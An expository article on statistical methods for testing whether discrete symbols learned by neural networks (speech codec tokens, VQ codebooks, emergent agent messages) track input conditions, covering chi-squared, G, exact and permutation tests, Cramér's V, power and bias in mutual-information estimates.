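# Statistical tests for whether learned discrete symbols track input conditions

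## Symbols, conditions and the table of counts

Some neural networks convert each piece of their input into one item from a finite list. A speech codec, which compresses audio and rebuilds it, may turn every 80 milliseconds of sound into a whole number between 1 and 2,048. A video model with a suitable attachment may turn each small patch of a clip into a number between 1 and 8. Researchers call these numbers discrete symbols, codes or tokens. Nobody assigns them meanings in advance. Training determines which inputs share a symbol, and people then look for a property of the input that varies with the symbol, such as the phoneme (the unit of speech sound) or the action on screen. Such a property is called a condition. Symbols track a condition if the two are statistically dependent, meaning that some symbols appear more often under one value of the condition than under another. Tracking in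 this sense does not establish causation or show that any part of the system uses the symbol.

### Where the symbols come from

Many of these symbols come from vector quantisation. An encoder network turns an input x into a vector z(x), often a few hundred numbers long. The system also keeps a codebook, a list of K learned vectors e₁, …, e_K of the same length. It finds the codebook vector nearest to z(x) and passes that one on in place of z(x). The symbol is the index of that nearest vector:

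s(x) = the k that minimises ‖z(x) − e_k‖

In *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017), van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu built this lookup into the VQ-VAE, a network that represents its input with codebook vectors and then reconstructs the input from them. Picking an index has no derivative, so training copies the gradient past the lookup. Training also moves each codebook vector towards the encoder outputs nearest to it, and a penalty keeps the encoder's outputs close to the codebook. One of their networks learned 128 codes from raw speech without phoneme labels. They then matched each code with the phoneme that most often accompanied it. This mapping gave the right phoneme, out of 41, in 49.3% of cases, compared with 7.2% for always choosing the most frequent phoneme.

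Later systems modify this design. Mimi, the codec that Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026) examine in *Probing the phon\* representations of the Mimi codebooks*, has eight codebooks, with later ones encoding what earlier ones left over, so every 80-millisecond window yields eight symbols. Chung, Tang and Glass (2020), in *Vector-Quantized Autoregressive Predictive Coding*, replace distances with a network layer that scores every code, and select the code with the highest score. Baek, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete JEPA*, apply the nearest-vector lookup to vectors that summarise a whole image, whereas earlier image models mostly quantised small patches. What a symbol describes matters for testing, because a code for one patch of background can hardly track the shape of an object elsewhere in the frame unless the encoder has already combined information from the two.

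A codebook can also be built outside the network, for example with k-means. This algorithm takes a set of vectors and a chosen number of clusters, assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these two steps. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, used it to create training targets for a speech model. They first sorted frames of audio into 100 clusters by 39 standard acoustic measurements. After a round of training, they grouped the model's hidden vectors into 500 clusters and trained again on the new cluster numbers. Other researchers use clustering only for analysis. Pasad (2025), in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, lists the method among the tools for examining hidden vectors and notes that the user chooses the number of clusters.

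In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) attaches an eight-entry codebook to V-JEPA 2, a video encoder whose weights stay frozen. Liu attributes any structure in the symbols entirely to the encoder, because the encoder cannot adapt to the codebook. This slightly overstates the encoder's role, because the quantiser determines the number of cells and their rough shape, as Liu also acknowledges. A different codebook size K would give a different set of symbols from the same frozen network. The quantiser never received action labels, however, so it cannot have introduced them into the symbols.

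Symbols can also pass between networks. In a referential game, one network (the sender) receives an image and outputs a message built from a fixed vocabulary, and another (the receiver) uses the message to identify that image among distractors. *Co-evolution of language and agents in referential games* (2020) uses three distractors and trains the agents on task success. The agents start without a shared code and develop one because the receiver can succeed only if the message carries information that identifies the image. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that exchange messages while playing simple payoff games. In these games, it may be natural to compare a message with the sender's own next action. This broadens the meaning of "input condition", but the statistics are the same.

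### Why test them, and why counting is enough

The reasons for studying the symbols differ by system. *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026) notes that speech language models now learn to predict codec tokens directly. Any distinction that the tokens drop therefore never reaches the language model. V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting hidden vectors, so it produces no reconstructed output for a person to inspect. Liu proposes the symbols as a substitute. With communicating agents, Lowe and colleagues hope that people who understand the messages could monitor the agents' behaviour.

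These questions are harder to answer with the continuous vectors, because a V-JEPA 2 vector has 1,024 components and practically never occurs twice. To compare the vectors under two conditions, a researcher has to estimate a probability density in 1,024 dimensions or use a method that detects one particular kind of relation. Canonical correlation analysis, for instance, finds weighted sums of the components that correlate with the condition. A linear classifier does something similar but requires training.

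With symbols, a probability estimate is a count divided by a total. Hsu and colleagues estimate the joint probability of phoneme i and cluster j as the number of frames that have both, divided by the total number of frames. Lowe and colleagues do the same with messages and actions, averaging over episodes of the game. This method doesn't assume a shape for the distribution or a linear relation between vectors and condition.

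Every vector in a cell becomes the same symbol, so a difference between conditions that lies within cells does not show up in the counts, even if a classifier using the raw vectors would find it. Failure to find dependence in the symbols is therefore only weak evidence that the network's vectors are independent of the condition.

### The table of counts

S denotes the symbol and L the condition, also called the label. Each symbol must be given a label before counting, and this involves decisions. Mimi's windows last 80 milliseconds. In the two sentences that Saloev and colleagues analysed, phonemes last 82 and 74 milliseconds on average, with standard deviations above 45 milliseconds, so a window often straddles two or more phonemes. Saloev and colleagues gave each token the phoneme that fills the largest share of its window. A different rule would move some counts from one row of the table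 to another.

A contingency table records how often each symbol occurs under each condition. For example, a hypothetical network with four symbols receives 100 inputs under each of two conditions, A and B. Each input yields one symbol and is independent of the other inputs. Frames cut from the same recording would violate this independence assumption.

| | Symbol 1 | Symbol 2 | Symbol 3 | Symbol 4 | Total |
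|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Condition B | 25 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 65 | 60 | 45 | 30 | 200 |

Dividing a cell's count by the grand total gives a joint frequency, which is 40/200 = 0.20 for symbol 1 and condition A. Dividing a row or column total by the grand total gives a marginal frequency, which ignores the other variable. The marginal frequency is 65/200 = 0.325 for symbol 1 and 100/200 = 0.5 for condition A.

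Dividing a cell by its row total gives a different conditional frequency from dividing it by its column total. Among inputs under A, symbol 1 has frequency 40/100 = 0.40. Among inputs that received symbol 1, condition A has frequency 40/65, or about 0.62. The second figure depends on the experimenter's choice to collect equal numbers of A and B. If the experiment had included 300 inputs under A with the same proportions across the row, symbol 1 would have occurred 120 times under A, and the second figure would have risen to 120/145, or about 0.83, with no change in the network.

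Two variables are independent when every joint probability equals the product of its marginals:

p(s, l) = p(s) × p(l) for every symbol s and condition l

Equivalently, symbols and conditions are independent when the symbols have the same distribution under every condition. In the invented table, the product of the marginal frequencies for symbol 1 and condition A is 0.325 × 0.5 = 0.1625, but the observed joint frequency is 0.20. Symbol 2 occurs 30 times under both A and B, so it doesn't help distinguish them, and any dependence is in the other columns. But independence is a property of true probabilities, and the table contains frequencies from a sample. Even two batches of 100 inputs from the same condition would almost never give identical rows, so we need a test of independence to judge whether a gap of this size is more than chance.

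### Entropy, in bits and nats

Several of the statistics applied to such tables rest on entropy, the average unpredictability of a variable:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

Entropy is zero when one symbol always occurs, and its maximum is log K, reached when all K symbols are equally common. The base of the logarithm sets the unit, as Shannon (1948) explained in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Base 2 gives bits, and base e gives natural units, now usually called nats. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. For the invented table, the entropy of the symbols is 1.94 bits, or 1.35 nats, just short of the two-bit maximum for four symbols. The entropy of the condition is exactly 1 bit, because A and B are equally common.

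Papers sometimes mix units. Saloev and colleagues give entropies in bits, but their Jensen–Shannon divergences, which measure the distance between two distributions, have a maximum of ln 2 and so are in nats. A divergence of 0.693 in their results is therefore the maximum, but someone reading it as bits would take it for about two thirds of the maximum.

In the same study, the remaining entropy depends heavily on which variable is known. The token nearly determines the phoneme, leaving an average of 0.31 bits of entropy in one of the two sentences. Knowing the phoneme leaves 2.58 bits of entropy in the token, equivalent to about six equally likely tokens (2 to the power 2.58).

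An entropy also needs to be compared with the right maximum. Saloev and colleagues compare the 0.31 bits with 11 bits, the maximum for 2,048 tokens. But the entropy measures uncertainty about the phoneme, and with about 25 phonemes in the data, its maximum is log₂ 25, or 4.6 bits. The 0.31 bits is still low compared with 4.6, though less so than compared with 11.

Messages can have low entropy without depending on the input. An agent that always sends the same message has a message entropy of zero, as Lowe and colleagues point out, but its messages do not track what it observes.

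### Four different claims

When someone reports that a network's symbols "encode" phonemes or actions, the report may amount to any of four claims:

- Dependence: the symbols' frequencies differ between the conditions.
- Strength: they differ by a lot, so that knowing the symbol removes much of the uncertainty about the condition.
- Specificity: the symbols depend on this condition, and not merely on something else that varies along with it.
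- Use: the system uses the symbol to stand for the condition.

Dependence is the weakest of them. It covers what Lowe and colleagues call positive signaling, where an agent's messages are statistically dependent on its observations or actions in some way. They remark that most agents able to communicate will meet this loose definition to some degree, so it makes sense to ask about strength as well.

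A statistically significant association can still be weak. Liu reports differences between action categories that, by the test Liu applied, would arise by chance less than once in ten thousand times. But the mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing the other, is only 0.036 to 0.117 bits. Knowing for certain which of two equally common actions a clip shows would provide one bit. The association is much stronger in Mimi's first codebook, where Saloev and colleagues find that a single phoneme accounts for about 89% of a typical token's occurrences.

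More data of the same kind will not establish specificity. Liu contrasts archery with bowling to vary the angle of the grip, but the archers in these videos are outdoors and the bowlers are indoors. Symbols that responded only to daylight would also produce a difference between the two rows. Liu concedes this, and claims only that the symbols distinguish the categories. In speech, Chung and colleagues caution that information about who is speaking may be correlated with the recording channel, so a code that seems to track the speaker may be tracking the microphone. The invented table could not reveal such a confound either, because all eight counts would be the same if every input under A were also brighter than every input under B.

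A table of symbol counts by condition cannot show whether anything downstream uses the symbols. Agents can send informative messages that nobody acts on. Testing for use requires changing the symbols and observing the result. Saloev and colleagues tried this on eight sentences from one speaker, using a speech recogniser to transcribe the rebuilt audio. Passing the speech through Mimi without changing any tokens gave a word error rate of 0.493. Replacing every token of the first codebook with one constant value raised it to 0.701, so the rebuilt speech depends on that codebook as a whole. Replacing a single token left the rate at 0.493. The experiment therefore leaves open whether Mimi's decoder treats any particular token as standing for the phoneme it reliably accompanies.

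## Tests of independence and what a rejection shows

A test of independence measures how far all eight counts in the invented table lie from the counts expected under independence. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if independence holds. Researchers reject independence when the p-value falls below a threshold, usually 0.05 or 0.01. Because the calculation assumes independence, a p-value of 0.05 does not mean that independence has a 5% chance of being true.

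### Pearson's chi-squared

If symbols and conditions are independent, the expected count in a cell is the grand total multiplied by the two marginal frequencies. This simplifies to

E = (row total × column total) / n

where n is the number of observations. For symbol 1 under A, E is 100 × 65 / 200, or 32.5. Pearson's statistic adds up the squared gaps between the observed counts O and the expected counts, after dividing each by E:

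χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Dividing by E puts the gaps on a common scale. A count that averages E over repeated samples typically varies by about √E, so a gap of 5 is noticeable when E is 15 and trivial when E is 1,500.

| | Symbol 1 | Symbol 2 | Symbol 3 | Symbol 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed under A | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Observed under B | 25 | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| Expected under each | 32.5 | 30 | 22.5 | 15 |
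| Contribution to χ² (both cells) | 3.46 | 0 | 0.56 | 3.33 |

The contributions sum to 7.35. Whether that is large depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of cells that can vary freely once the totals are fixed. Here, given the totals and three of the counts under A, we can find the other five counts by subtraction. In general, a table with R conditions and K symbols has (R − 1)(K − 1) degrees of freedom, so this one has 3. Pearson got the number wrong in 1900, and Fisher corrected it in 1924 (Berrett and Samworth, 2021, *USP*).

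If the variables are independent and the expected counts are large, χ² approximately follows the chi-squared distribution with that many degrees of freedom. With 3 degrees of freedom, its average is 3 and it exceeds 7.81 in 5% of samples. The invented table's χ² is just below 7.81, with a p-value of about 0.06.

The arithmetic is the same as for a test of independence, but strictly this is a test of homogeneity, because the experimenter decided to collect 100 inputs under each condition. Tygert (2012), in *Testing the significance of assuming homogeneity in contingency-tables/cross-tabulations*, explains that the two models differ only in whether the sampling process fixes one set of totals.

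The G statistic compares the same counts through a logarithm:

G = 2 Σ O ln(O / E)

The G statistic equals 2n times the plug-in estimate of mutual information in nats. Researchers compare it with the same chi-squared distribution as Pearson's statistic. For the invented table, G is 7.45 and the p-value is 0.059, so the choice between the two statistics hardly matters here. They can differ considerably when some counts are small.

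### Exact counting and shuffled labels

The chi-squared distribution only approximates the distributions of χ² and G, and the approximation can be poor with few observations. Suppose there are eight independent inputs, four under condition A and four under condition B. Symbol 1 appears for all four inputs under A, and symbol 2 for all four under B. Every expected count is 2, χ² is 8 with one degree of freedom, and the approximate p-value is 0.005.

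Fisher's exact test replaces the approximation with counting. It considers every table that has the same row and column totals as the observed one. Under independence, a table with two conditions has probability

P = [C(c₁, a₁) × … × C(c_K, a_K)] / C(n, n_A)

Here a_k is the count of symbol k under A, c_k is that symbol's total count, n_A is the number of inputs under A, and C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from m. The p-value is the combined probability of all tables that are no more probable than the observed one. With eight inputs, there are 70 ways to choose which four carry the label A. One gives the observed table and another gives its mirror image, so the exact p-value is 2/70, or 0.029, which is six times the approximate value.

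Fisher's test treats both sets of totals as fixed in advance, whereas an experimenter usually fixes only the number of inputs per condition. In that case the test is conservative, meaning that it produces fewer false rejections than the threshold permits and misses some real dependence. There is also a practical obstacle, because the number of possible tables becomes enormous as the codebook grows. A permutation test avoids listing them all by drawing from them at random:

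1. Compute a statistic T, such as χ² or G, from the real data.
2. Shuffle the condition labels among the observations, leaving each observation's symbol in place, and compute T again.
3. Repeat the shuffle B times.
4. Let b be the number of shuffles in which T was at least as large as in the real data.
5. Report the p-value (b + 1) / (B + 1).

Shuffling the labels preserves how often each symbol and each label occurs while breaking any link between them. The test requires no minimum expected count or theoretical distribution. It does assume that observations are interchangeable under independence, which is not true of frames from one recording.

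The ones added in the last step count the real labelling as one more arrangement alongside the B shuffled ones. If symbols and labels are independent, the real labelling's T is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values, so it ranks highest with probability 1/(B + 1). No valid p-value can be smaller than that, and with 999 shuffles the minimum is 0.001. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) reaches the same formula by including the original labelling among the permutations and then taking the proportion without adding ones.

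Many programs have instead reported b/B, which can be zero. This is an unbiased estimate of the p-value from infinitely many shuffles, but it produces too many false rejections. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, derive the actual false rejection rate at a threshold α as (⌊Bα⌋ + 1)/(B + 1), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 20 shuffles and a 5% threshold, the rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. The excess shrinks as B grows, but it becomes serious again when someone runs thousands of tests, such as one per symbol.

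The corrected formula, (b + 1)/(B + 1), is slightly conservative. It gives a value a little above the exact p-value because random shuffles sometimes reproduce the original arrangement. When 1,000 other values of the statistic are possible, Phipson and Smyth find that the formula overstates a p-value of 0.05 by about 2%. More shuffles cannot make up for a shortage of data. In the eight-input example, the full set of 70 labellings gives a p-value of 0.029, and a million shuffles would only bring the estimate closer to that figure.

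### Why large codebooks cause trouble

Textbooks give different rules for when the chi-squared approximation is safe. Berrett and Samworth quote one that requires every expected count to be at least 1 and at most 20% of them to be below 5. Another requires all of them to be at least 5. Their example, a table of marital status against education for 300 people, satisfies the first rule but not the second.

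Both rules are hard to satisfy with a learned codebook. A full table for the 2,048 tokens of Mimi's first codebook and the 25 or so phonemes in Saloev and colleagues' data would have 51,200 cells. Even if all tokens and phonemes were equally common, an expected count of 5 in every cell would take 256,000 tokens, or more than five and a half hours of speech at 80 milliseconds per token. In practice, some tokens and phonemes are far rarer than others, so reaching that count in the rarest cells would take much more speech.

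A large sample does not guarantee the intended false rejection rate either. Berrett and Samworth construct two-by-two tables in which symbol and condition are independent, yet Pearson's test rejects at up to ten times the intended 1% rate, however large n becomes. Suppose there are ten million independent observations, and a symbol and a condition each occur independently at a rate of one in 10,000. The expected number of joint occurrences is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is about 9.5%. A single joint occurrence adds about (1 − 0.1)²/0.1, or 8.1, to the test statistic, which is enough to exceed the 1% threshold of 6.63.

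For text, which contains many rare words, Dunning's *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* recommended likelihood-ratio tests, such as G, over methods that assume normally distributed counts. G handles the example above better, since a single joint occurrence no longer crosses the threshold. But Berrett and Samworth show that G is unreliable in other cases. If the expected joint count is 3.4 and the pair never appears, G is 6.8, which exceeds the same threshold. This happens by chance 3.3% of the time. Taking the p-value from shuffled labels controls the false-rejection rate for both statistics.

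Unused codebook entries cause a separate problem, because a symbol that never occurs has an expected count of zero under every condition, which makes its terms in χ² zero divided by zero. The usual remedy is to drop the symbol's column and reduce the degrees of freedom to match. If the invented table came from an eight-entry codebook with four entries unused, χ² would still be 7.35, but taking the degrees of freedom from the codebook size would give 7 instead of 3, and a p-value of 0.39 instead of 0.06. Liu makes this mistake, setting the degrees of freedom at 7 because K is 8, although the trained quantiser uses five entries and only two or three of them appear in any one comparison. On its own, the mistake makes the p-values too large, so it cannot explain why they are so small. A more serious weakness of these p-values is that Liu counts patches of the same video as independent observations.

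Dropping a column also narrows the claim if the entry is rare and happened not to appear in the sample. Berrett and Samworth note that the test then covers only the remaining symbols. Nothing is lost if the entry is dead, meaning that no input ever reaches it. A researcher can often tell the two cases apart by checking how often the entry occurs in a larger unlabelled set.

Rare entries with nonzero probability can hide an obvious discrepancy. Perkins, Tygert and Ward (2011), in *Chi-square and classical exact tests often wildly misreport significance*, show this for a related problem, checking counts against one fully specified distribution. Their model gives two categories a probability of 1/4 each and spreads the remaining half evenly over all the others. In their data, 15 of 20 draws fall in the first category and 5 in the second. If the model were right, the chance that none of the 20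 would land in the other categories is about one in a million. Yet as they divide the remaining half into more and more categories, the p-values from χ² and G approach 1. Any draw in a very improbable category adds an enormous term to χ², and samples that really come from the model contain many such draws. The observed sample has none, so its χ² is not unusually large by comparison. They computed these p-values by simulation, so using an exact null distribution does not correct a statistic that gives the rare categories too much weight.

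Merging rare symbols until the counts are large enough can destroy the evidence of dependence. *A Normal Test for Independence via Generalized Mutual Information* (Zhang and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which two variables each have one common value with probability 0.9 and ten rare values with probability 0.01 each. The variables are dependent because each rare value of one can occur with only one of the rare values of the other. Merging the ten rare values on each side leaves a two-by-two table with probabilities 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. These are exactly the products of the marginals, so no amount of merged data would reveal the dependence.

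### The USP test

Berrett and Samworth's own proposal removes the division by E. The U-statistic permutation test, or USP test, starts from the sum of squared gaps between the joint probabilities and the products of the marginals:

D = Σ (p(s, l) − p(s) p(l))²

D is zero only under independence. Putting sample frequencies into this formula would give a biased estimate, partly because squaring makes sampling errors in either direction positive. The USP test therefore uses an estimate that averages over every set of four distinct observations, which makes it unbiased. Berrett and Samworth prove that no other unbiased estimator of D has a variance as low. In practice, a short formula based on the counts gives the same result. The test then computes a p-value by shuffling the labels, 999 times by default in their software.

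The USP test drops the denominator, so it puts more weight on common symbols than χ² does. In the invented table, symbols 1 and 4 contribute almost equally to χ², at 47% and 45%, although the gap is 7.5 for symbol 1 and only 5 for symbol 4. In the plain sum of squared gaps, symbol 1, the more common of the two, contributes 64% and symbol 4 contributes 29%.

The USP test's advantage depends on where the dependence lies. In one simulation, Berrett and Samworth drew samples of 100 observations from a table whose cell probabilities halve with each step right or down, and changed the probabilities of only the four most probable cells. When each changed by 0.06, the USP test detected the dependence in 89% of samples at the 5% level. G detected it in 59% and Pearson's χ² in 28%, even with p-values from shuffled labels. In another simulation, all the cells had nearly equal probabilities and the dependence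 was spread across the table. The three tests then performed about equally well, as expected when the denominators are almost constant.

The gains on real data were smaller. Berrett and Samworth repeatedly subsampled half of the observations in a table of eye colour by sex. The USP test rejected independence in 30% of the subsamples, compared with 24.5% for Pearson's test and 23.2% for the G-test. On the marital-status table, the USP test gave a p-value of 0.001 and Pearson's test gave 0.0235. With 999 shuffles, 0.001 is the smallest possible p-value, so it shows only that no shuffled table was as extreme as the real one.

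A codebook may well track a condition through its rare symbols, for example if one rare code appears almost exclusively with one rare phoneme. Dropping the denominator is then a disadvantage. Perkins and colleagues tested an unweighted statistic similar to D. In one hypothetical table whose discrepancies were in the rare cells, it gave a p-value of 0.131, against 0.0015 for χ² and 0.00016 for G. They recommend using an unweighted statistic together with G when rare categories matter. For a large codebook that seems the sensible choice, with both tested by shuffling labels and the statistics chosen before looking at the results.

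### The generalised mutual information test

For sparse tables, Zhang and Zhang instead raise every joint probability to a power, 2 in their simulations, and rescale the results to sum to 1. The transformed variables are independent exactly when the original ones are. They then split the mutual information of the transformed variables into two parts. Under independence, each part, suitably scaled, approaches a normal distribution as the sample grows, and the test uses whichever part is larger in absolute value. The test does not require knowing how many symbols or conditions exist, so unused entries are not a problem.

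The simulations use 11 symbols and 11 conditions, arranged as in the merging example, with all the dependence among the rare values. The figures below are the percentages of samples in which each test rejected independence at the 1% level. Pearson's test here uses degrees of freedom based on only the rows and columns that appeared in the sample.

| Probability of the common value | n | False rejections: new test | False rejections: Pearson | Dependence detected: new test | Dependence detected: Pearson |
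|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 500 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 13 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 82 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 14.4 | 2 | 64 |

In sparse tables, the new test's false rejection rate stays much closer to the intended 1%. But the test loses much of its power to detect dependence, and in the sparsest case it rejects dependent data hardly more often than independent data. Zhang and Zhang prefer Pearson's test whenever the usual rule about expected counts is satisfied. Their comparison leaves out Pearson's statistic with shuffled labels, which would control false rejections without relying on the normal approximation. The theory also requires that neither variable be uniformly distributed, so it doesn't cover experiments with equal numbers of inputs under every condition, like the invented one. For most work on learned symbols, a permutation test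 therefore seems better.

### Ten times the data, and Cramér's V

Suppose the experimenter collects ten times as many inputs and every count in the invented table grows tenfold, so that symbol 1 occurs 400 times under A and 250 times under B. The conditional frequencies are unchanged, so knowing the symbol helps someone guess the condition exactly as much as before. But each gap O − E is ten times larger and its square is a hundred times larger. Since E is also ten times larger, dividing by it leaves each term ten times larger. χ² therefore rises from 7.35 to 73.5, and the p-value falls from 0.06 to less than one in a thousand trillion.

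The p-value thus combines the strength of the association with the amount of data. Cramér's V removes the second ingredient:

V = √( χ² / (n × min(R − 1, K − 1)) )

V ranges from 0, when there is no association, to 1, when one variable completely determines the other. For the invented table, V is √(7.35/200), or 0.19, and it is still 0.19 after the tenfold increase.

But V has a bias of its own. Sampling noise makes χ² positive even under perfect independence, and V with it. Bergsma (2013), in *A bias-correction for Cramér’s and Tschuprow’s*, proposes subtracting the amount that chance contributes on average. Writing φ² for χ²/n, the correction is

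φ̃² = max(0, φ² − (R − 1)(K − 1)/(n − 1))

The correction also replaces the number of rows, R, with the slightly smaller R − (R − 1)²/(n − 1), and the number of columns, K, with the matching expression, before computing V as usual. The corrected V is 0.15 for the original table and 0.19 for the tenfold one, where chance contributes much less.

Bergsma's simulations show the largest improvement for large tables and small samples, which are usual with codebooks. If 500 symbols all appear in 5,000 observations and are independent of the condition, the uncorrected V will be around √(499/4,999), or 0.32, for any number of conditions up to 500. Someone comparing this with the invented table's 0.19 would wrongly conclude that the larger codebook tracks its condition more closely.

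### What a rejection allows one to conclude

When the observations are independent and the p-value is sound, a rejection supports the claim of dependence, the weakest of the four claims, for the population the inputs came from. Three symbols in a codebook of 2,048 can be enough to produce a very small p-value, so a researcher has to look at the contributions of individual cells to find out how many symbols are involved and which ones. In the invented table, symbols 1 and 4 account for 92% of χ².

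With enough data, a rejection is also almost inevitable. Kilgarriff (2005) argues that, because people do not choose words at random, the hypothesis of no association between word counts is never true, and whether a researcher rejects it depends on having enough data. Much the same applies to a network's symbols. Two sets of recordings or videos nearly always differ in something, if only loudness or lighting. If a codebook responds even faintly to that difference, the test will reject independence once the sample is large enough. Readers therefore learn little from a rejection on a million tokens, and more from V or the mutual information.

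### When the test does not reject

The original table gave a p-value of 0.06, so a researcher working at the 5% level would report no significant dependence. This result does not show that the symbols are independent of the condition, because a test can miss real dependence. The test's power is the probability that it rejects independence when independence is false.

If the conditional frequencies in the invented table are the true probabilities, χ² follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, a shifted version of the ordinary one, across repeated experiments. For two conditions the shift is n × V², which with 100 inputs per condition is 200 × 0.0368, or about 7.35. The probability that χ² exceeds 7.81 is then about 0.61, so about 39% of these experiments would fail to detect the dependence. Raising the power to 80% requires a shift of about 10.9, or roughly 150 inputs per condition.

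The required sample grows quickly as the association weakens, because the shift depends on the square of V. With four symbols and two conditions, detecting a V of 0.1 with 80% power takes about 1,090 inputs in total. A larger codebook also requires more inputs. With 100 symbols and the same V of 0.19, the test would have 99 degrees of freedom and need about 1,100 inputs instead of 300, even before allowing for small expected counts.

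To argue that symbols do not track a condition, a researcher therefore has to state how strong an association would have to be to matter, and show that the experiment would probably have detected it. With 100 inputs per condition, the invented experiment could not support that argument even for a V of 0.19.

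## Estimating mutual information from counts

Cramér's V has no unit, so a V of 0.19 is hard to interpret by itself. Mutual information expresses dependence in bits or nats, as the average reduction in uncertainty about the condition from knowing the symbol:

I(S; L) = H(L) − H(L | S)

H(L | S) is the conditional entropy. To compute it, take the entropy of the condition among the inputs that share a symbol, then average over symbols in proportion to how often each occurs. An equivalent formula compares every joint probability with the value it would have under independence:

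I(S; L) = Σ p(s, l) ln [ p(s, l) / (p(s) p(l)) ]

Mutual information is zero only when the symbol and the condition are independent. It is also symmetric, so the symbol and the condition give the same amount of information about each other.

In the invented table, the entropy of the condition is 1 bit when the symbol is unknown. It is 0.96 bits for inputs with symbol 1, 1 bit for symbol 2, 0.99 bits for symbol 3 and 0.92 bits for symbol 4. The weighted average is 0.973 bits, so the mutual information is 0.027 bits (0.0186 nats), and knowing the symbol removes less than 3% of the uncertainty about the condition.

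### Bounds, and what the average hides

Mutual information cannot exceed H(L), because conditional entropy cannot be negative, and by symmetry it cannot exceed H(S). With two conditions the maximum is one bit, however large the codebook. Dividing mutual information by one of the entropies gives a normalised score. For two equally common conditions, the undivided mutual information equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two rows. The quantiser computes each symbol from the encoder's vector, so the true mutual information between symbols and conditions cannot exceed that between vectors and conditions. An estimate from a small sample may exceed both.

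Mutual information is an average, so it can be tiny even when one symbol identifies the condition every time it occurs. For example, if conditions A and B are equally common and a symbol occurs in 1% of inputs, always under A, that symbol contributes only 0.01 bits.

The value also depends on the mix of conditions in the experiment. If three quarters of the inputs came from A, with the same symbol frequencies under A and B as before, the mutual information would drop from 0.0186 to 0.0141 nats without any change in the network. Values from two studies that sampled conditions in different proportions are therefore not directly comparable.

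### Why the plug-in estimate is too high

The 0.0186 nats is a plug-in estimate, because it uses observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities. Substitution shows why G is 2n times this estimate. O/E equals the joint frequency divided by the product of the marginal frequencies, and O is n times the joint frequency. Hence

G = 2 Σ O ln(O / E) = 2n × Î

where Î is the plug-in estimate in nats. For the invented table, 2 × 200 × 0.0186 gives the G of 7.45 from the test of independence.

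The chi-squared distribution that G approximately follows under independence has a mean equal to its degrees of freedom, (R − 1)(K − 1). Dividing by 2n gives the average plug-in estimate when the true value is zero:

average of Î ≈ (R − 1)(K − 1) / 2n

For the invented table this is 3/400, or 0.0075 nats, about 40% of the estimate. The bias is upward because random fluctuations make the rows of the table differ, and the estimator counts any difference between rows as information, with no negative estimates to compensate.

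The bias is much larger for codebooks of realistic size. With 500 symbols, 40 phones (speech sounds) and 100,000 independent frames, the formula gives a bias of 0.097 nats, or 0.14 bits. This is more than the largest value Liu reports for the video symbols, though Liu's tables are far smaller and so have much less bias. With 100 symbols, the bias would be only 0.019 nats. *Inhibition does not affect the timing code for vocalizations*, a study of the mouse auditory midbrain, found that estimated information rose with the number of response classes even for artificial random responses, whose true mutual information was zero.

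Repeating the experiment would not reveal the error, because the estimates would all be close to 0.1 nats. *Ranking by Dependence* (Steck, 2012) gives the standard deviation of the plug-in estimate under independence as √(d/2)/n nats, where d is the degrees of freedom. For the 500-by-40 table with 100,000 frames, this is 0.001 nats.

With only 5,000 frames, the formula gives 1.95 nats, but it no longer holds because it assumes large expected counts, and the average across the table's 20,000 cells is 0.25. If the symbols are independent of the phones, and all symbols and all phones are equally common, a direct calculation puts the average plug-in estimate at about 1.50 nats, or 41% of the phone entropy.

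### The Miller–Madow correction

The oldest remedy subtracts the approximate bias from the mutual information estimate. This bias is derived from the bias of each entropy estimate. Chance makes some values more frequent in a sample than in its source, so the sample looks less evenly spread and the plug-in entropy is too low on average. For a variable with m possible values and a sample of size n, the shortfall is about (m − 1)/(2n) nats. The Miller–Madow correction, based on work Miller published in 1955, adds this amount back to the entropy estimate.

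Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, extends the result to two discrete variables by treating each pair of values as one value of a single combined variable. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Write mutual information as H(S) + H(L) − H(S, L), where H(S, L) is the entropy of the pair.
2. Apply the single-entropy formula to each term. The shortfalls are (K − 1)/2n, (R − 1)/2n and (RK − 1)/2n.
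3. Combine them with their signs. The shortfall in the joint entropy is the largest and enters with a minus sign, so the estimate comes out too high by (R − 1)(K − 1)/2n.

This matches the figure from the chi-squared distribution, but the derivation does not assume independence. It assumes that every cell of the table has a nonzero probability. If only M cells have nonzero probability, the same steps give a bias of (M − R − K + 1)/2n. When each symbol occurs under just one condition, M equals K and the bias becomes slightly negative. The upward bias therefore tends to be smaller when dependence is strong than when it is weak.

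The same calculation shows that conditional entropies are underestimated. Saloev and colleagues found that 0.31 bits of phoneme entropy remained once the token was known, but the true value could be higher if many tokens occurred only a few times.

Bâ illustrates the correction with a model of car insurance that has three age classes and four claim classes. The true mutual information is 0.0097 nats. With 100 drivers the bias is 0.03 nats, about three times the true value, and in simulations the corrected estimates centre near the true value. Bâ recommends the correction for samples of up to 200 and considers it optional for samples of 500 or more. That advice suits a table of 12 cells, but for a codebook the number of observations per cell matters, and 5,000 frames can be far too few.

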